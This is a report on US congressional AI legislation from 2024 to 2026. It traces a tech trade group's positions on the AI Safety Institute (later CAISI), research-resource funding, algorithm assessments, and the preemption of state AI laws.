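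In the House committee, the complaints came from Democrats who wanted a stronger bill. On 11 September Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat and a cosponsor, said the bill "significantly underfunds" NIST's work, according to DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024). She also regretted the loss of the name AI Safety Institute, which she said could confuse partners abroad, though she acknowledged the mission would stay the same. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, pointed out that Britain and Canada were spending far more on their institutes. She offered an amendment to remove the bill's $10 million funding figure, then withdrew it. Frank Lucas, the Republican chair, replied that the figure matched the previous year's funding and that he did not want to "hand over a blank check". The committee approved the bill by voice vote.

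ITI and its allies had asked for "necessary resources" in October without naming a sum. Leaving out the figure kept the coalition together but gave Congress no guidance on how much to provide, the question that divided the House committee.

### What became of the institute

Neither bill reached a floor vote. DLA Piper had suggested in September that some of the House committee's AI provisions could pass as part of the annual defense bill, but neither bill became law. Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 to the Senate on 18 December, about two weeks before that Congress ended.

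The institute continued under the new administration without a statute establishing it. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill as S. 3952 on 26 February 2026, replacing the AI Safety Institute with CAISI. It would still have NIST develop voluntary standards and run testbeds with the national laboratories. The bill reflects priorities in President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). It was still in committee at the end of August, according to the bill-tracking site Modern Action.

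*Future of AI Innovation* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) includes supporting statements from groups such as ARI, SIIA and ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, but none from ITI. ITI clearly supports the general idea, though. In June 2026, Mike Flynn told the Senate Banking Committee on ITI's behalf that Congress should "codify and increase funding for" CAISI (*Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, 2026).

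ITI has also endorsed a separate House bill, H.R. 9363, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*. The committee approved the bill unanimously in late June 2026. It would rename the body again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. ITI has now supported the body under four names, of which only the first, AI Safety Institute, includes the word "safety". The bill would also authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum Congress had appropriated for 2026. Obernolte, the sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew the right amount.

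### The CREATE AI Act

ITI also backed H.R. 5077, the CREATE AI Act, which would have written the National AI Research Resource into law. The resource gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and software that they could not afford on their own. The National Science Foundation began running a pilot version in January 2024. Lang endorsed the bill in 2023, arguing that companies of all sizes should be able to work with federal research centers.

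Obernolte later said the resource was meant to keep advanced research from happening only "behind closed doors by large companies". ITI represents many of those companies, but the bill posed little threat to them. Academic researchers rarely compete with them for customers and often train their future employees. A public program that needs chips and cloud services may also buy them from ITI's members.

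The House Science Committee approved the bill on 11 September 2024, at the same meeting as H.R. 9497, and added $430 million a year for six years. That annual amount was 43 times the single year's authorization for the AI center. The Senate committee had approved a companion bill in July without any money. Neither became law, and in June 2026 the House committee voted 29–0 for a new bill to authorize the resource.

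ITI did not sign the letter that SIIA (2024) and 13 other groups sent to House leaders that September in support of the CREATE AI Act. It had already endorsed the bill twice, most recently in a 6 September letter backing eight AI bills before the House committee. Its absence from the list of supporters for S. 3952 is therefore weak evidence that it objected to that bill.

Most of the eight bills would have funded education and research or had NIST write guidance. H.R. 9466, for example, would have had NIST catalog ways of describing an AI system's training data, performance and risks. Lucas compared the idea to a nutrition label. He told the committee that the bills before it "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements", according to the transcript in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024). ITI could support them without giving up its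 view that Congress should look for gaps before writing new rules.

### Compulsory algorithm assessments

ITI was less willing to accept duties on companies. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 House bill, would have required companies to evaluate the design of certain algorithms and assess their effects. In June 2022, ITI testified in support of a federal privacy law but objected to these provisions. The bill did not pass before that Congress ended. In November 2023, Lang asked the same House committee to take up privacy again and repeated the objections without naming the bill.

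She argued that the requirements might have covered all algorithms, including many technologies "well beyond AI". This objection is fair if the requirements would have applied to a program that sorts email. But a lender can deny someone a loan using a simple scoring formula as easily as using a neural network. ITI usually focuses on how a technology is used, which suggests limiting assessments to important decisions, whatever the technique.

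Lang also thought that looking only at the algorithm would miss other sources of bias, such as the training data and the setting where a company uses the system. She was right, since a hiring program with a sound design can still learn from a record of biased hiring. But this is a reason to assess the whole system, which would cost companies more.

ITI also wanted standards for measuring bias to mature before any mandate. The AI Safety Institute was one place where the government could develop these standards, so ITI's support for the institute fits with its request for delay. But Lang did not say how good the standards would have to be before ITI would accept a mandate.

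### Export controls, deepfakes and accountability

Other AI bills of 2024 would have placed more direct limits on companies or users. SIIA supported the DEFIANCE Act, which would have made people liable for creating or sharing sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent. It also supported a bill requiring disclaimers on AI-generated election advertisements. It opposed the ENFORCE Act because it feared that requiring export licenses for AI models would help foreign competitors. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act the same day as S. 4178.

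ITI took no position on any of these bills in its July and October letters, which dealt only with the institute. SIIA's views are a poor guide to ITI's, since the two associations have different members. Lobbying disclosures would not show ITI's position either, because they list the bills an organization lobbied on but not the side it took.

ITI's later views on export controls are clearer. In June 2026 Flynn asked Congress to give the Commerce Department's export control bureau more money and clear direction, and to let it set the detailed technical limits. He criticized the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track exported AI chips, because foreign customers might see it as a sign of American government control. These arguments concern chips and how Congress and the bureau should divide the work, so they are not evidence of what ITI thought in 2024 about licensing AI model exports.

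## The House task force report and the question of state laws

The House began its own review of AI while senators were still working on their roadmap. In February 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, to work out what regulatory standards and congressional action AI would require. The standing committees, not the task force, had the power to approve bills.

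The task force consulted more than 100 experts and published its report on 17 December 2024, less than three weeks before the 118th Congress ended. The report has 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, according to its own count, quoted by Iyer and Hendrix (2024) in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*. Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, counted 85 recommendations. Accounts of the report's length range from 253 to 273 pages. It is unclear whether the task force consulted ITI, and no ITI statement on the report has been found.

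### Is the problem new?

The task force began by advising Congress to ask, before legislating, whether AI has created a problem, changed an old one or made no real difference to it. This is close to ITI's gap analysis, in which Strayer had asked whether existing law covers the harm. The two questions often lead to the same answer, as with a biased hiring tool, where both the problem and the law against it are old. But existing law can still cover an old problem badly, as with privacy, the one gap Strayer admitted. Asking whether a problem is new helps Congress decide whether a law should be specifically about AI, but is a poor way to decide whether a law is needed.

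The task force also endorsed regulation by sector, as ITI had. Under this approach, the FDA would still evaluate medical devices and banking regulators would still supervise lenders. Members added that these regulators needed the tools and expertise to deal with AI, a point missing from Strayer's list of existing laws.

ITI had little to dislike in the report's position on standards. The task force supported the American practice in which companies and other experts write voluntary standards, and NIST takes part without dictating the result. It also wanted standards and technical evaluations that would help reduce flawed decisions by AI systems. It found no single best technique for authenticating content, much as Lang had argued in 2023.

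The House task force went further than ITI on highly consequential decisions, where it wanted people involved who could find and correct an AI system's mistakes. This is a heavier duty than the disclosure ITI had accepted. A bank can tell applicants about its scoring model in a sentence, but useful human review requires an employee with enough time, information and authority to overrule the score. A reviewer who lacks any of these will approve whatever the model produces.

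The task force was more cautious than ITI on privacy. It recommended that privacy laws apply generally and not single out particular technologies, but unlike Strayer, it did not ask Congress to displace state privacy laws. On liability, its health care chapter recommended support for developing standards. That recommendation leaves open how developers and deployers should divide liability for a harmful mistake, which Oxman had not settled either.

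Business groups welcomed the report. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), Jordan Crenshaw said that the findings closely matched the Chamber's call for rules based on sector and risk, and praised the attention to small businesses. One critic in Iyer and Hendrix's collection objected that AI adoption already faced few legislative hurdles. On that view, an incremental approach mostly prolongs a lack of protection. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a hurdle. Much general federal law applied to AI in December 2024, but Congress had written very little law specifically for it.

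### Floors and ceilings

The task force devoted a chapter to preemption but did not take a side. Its members found that preemption could serve several purposes and raised complex legal and policy questions. They recommended a study of the regulations that already apply to AI across sectors.

The task force also pointed out that preemption need not be all or nothing. Congress can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Suppose a federal law required lenders to tell applicants when AI had scored them. A state could also require an annual audit for bias if the federal law were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. Congress could also suspend state laws without replacing them with a federal rule, which is usually called a moratorium.

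How a preemption clause defines AI matters as much as the choice between these options. A broad definition could override state laws on ordinary software, including simple scoring formulas that lenders have used for decades. Under a narrow one, a state could regulate much the same product under another name. The task force sensibly advised Congress to fit its definitions to their purpose, but it left the difficult drafting to others.

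BSA's *House AI Report Sets Stage for Action* (2024) was less neutral. In it, Craig Albright, BSA's head of US government relations, praised the task force and said that national laws were the best way to set clear technology policy.

### ITI's call for a national standard

By the end of 2024, ITI had clearly asked Congress to preempt state privacy laws. It is uncertain whether ITI had also asked Congress to preempt state AI laws by then. ITI did not make that request in its two letters on the AI Safety Institute, but those letters dealt only with the institute.

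ITI's position was much clearer in 2025. In a reply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, probably that autumn, it asked the administration to work with Congress on a risk-based federal standard that would preempt state rules. According to ExecutiveGov, ITI warned that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, and blamed them for fragmented regulation and rising compliance costs. The number of bills is a poor measure of those costs, because most state bills fail and companies have to comply only with the ones that pass, although they may well pay lobbyists to follow the rest.

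On 10 December 2025 Oxman publicly urged President Trump and Congress to create a "clear, preemptive national framework" (MLex, *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'*, 2025). He said this would let businesses of every size build and deploy AI "without navigating fifty different regulatory regimes". Trump signed an executive order on the subject the next day.

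This request is in tension with what ITI said in 2023. Strayer's list of existing laws included product liability, which is mostly state law. A preemption clause that covered ordinary liability claims would remove some of the protection he had cited as a reason not to legislate. Congress could avoid this by preempting only state laws written specifically for AI. Oxman's published words don't make clear whether ITI would accept that limit.

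ITI's Mike Flynn testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026, a week after two House members released a draft bill to preempt some state AI laws. In his written testimony, Flynn endorsed more than a dozen bills, on subjects from export licensing to liquid cooling, but did not mention the draft, state AI laws or preemption. He warned that broad measures aimed at one part of the industry could have unintended effects on others. A rule on AI models, for example, would change how cloud companies allocate computing power and plan data centers. State rules could have the same effects, but he addressed the warning to Congress.

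The omission probably doesn't mean that ITI had changed its mind. The Banking Committee handles export controls, which took up much of the testimony, and other committees would normally deal with a general AI law. Oxman had also reportedly welcomed the draft as a way to "win the AI race", although this comes from an obscure website, Your AI Reference (*Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act*, 2026).

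### One rule or fifty?

The case for a national rule is strongest for the development of large models, because a company trains a model once and then offers it everywhere. If one big state requires a particular safety test, the company will probably run the test for the whole country, so that state's legislature has in effect made policy for people in other states, who did not elect it. Supporters of temporary preemption warned in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* that a few states could set the standard for everyone. Conflicting rules also hurt small companies most, because large ones can more easily afford lawyers in every state.

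The case for letting only Congress regulate AI is weaker for its use in hiring, lending or housing. Employers and lenders already follow different state laws in these areas, and a company that uses a hiring tool in Illinois can follow Illinois rules there without changing the model. ITI's own view that risk depends mainly on use supports the states here, because if the danger comes from what a local employer does with a system, it is not obvious why only Congress should regulate it.

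Another argument for state laws is that states can act now, while Congress has repeatedly failed to. A state law that works badly does limited damage and shows Congress what to avoid, while a weak federal ceiling would bind everyone until Congress changed it. In a November 2025 letter, Rep. Matsui (2025) and other members of Congress opposed both a renewed moratorium and a proposed executive order that would threaten states' federal funding to stop them from enforcing their AI laws.

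Preemption also affects bargaining in Congress. Companies that face many state laws have a reason to accept federal duties in return for uniformity. If Congress suspended the state laws first, the companies would already have most of what they wanted and much less reason to agree to anything else. That is a good argument against a moratorium, but not against a federal law that replaces state protections with equally strong ones.

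### Congress after the task force

The task force had recommended a study, but Congress tried a moratorium first. On 22 May 2025, five months after the recommendation, the House passed a budget package that included a ten-year ban on state and local enforcement of AI laws. The vote was 215–214, according to DLA Piper. In July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

Trump took up the cause in November, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). His December order called for a legislative proposal, and the White House published a four-page framework on 20 March 2026. In it, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", with some limits, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026).

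An order of this kind cannot override state laws by itself. The Constitution makes federal law superior to state law, but an executive order only directs the executive branch, and an agency can override state law only with authority from Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has fought federal preemption efforts on similar grounds since the December order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). WLF, which is far friendlier to business, likewise concluded that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise.

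On 4 June 2026, Rep. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Scott Franklin of Florida, a cosponsor of the effort, said in Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* that it built on the task force's work.

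Limiting preemption to state laws that target AI development is a reasonable way to keep one state from setting national policy, but it would give ITI less than it had requested. Oxman wanted relief for businesses that deploy AI as well as those that build it, and a bank using a lending model could still face different state rules on its use. The scope of preemption would also depend on how courts interpreted "targeting". A state law that required companies to test hiring models before selling them might count as regulating development, use or both.

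The draft satisfied few people. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group of House Democrats, said in its *STATEMENT* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive talks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Some industry groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), so Oxman's apparent welcome did not represent the whole industry.

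Other proposals followed, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act on oversight of the most advanced systems, which Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) mentioned in August. By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted a general law preempting state AI rules. A federal floor, which would leave companies with the fifty regimes that Oxman complained about, remained under discussion. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another technology trade group, pressed for a single national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

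The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will have to start again. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will then control the committees. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thought the new majority could bring a federal standard. Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.
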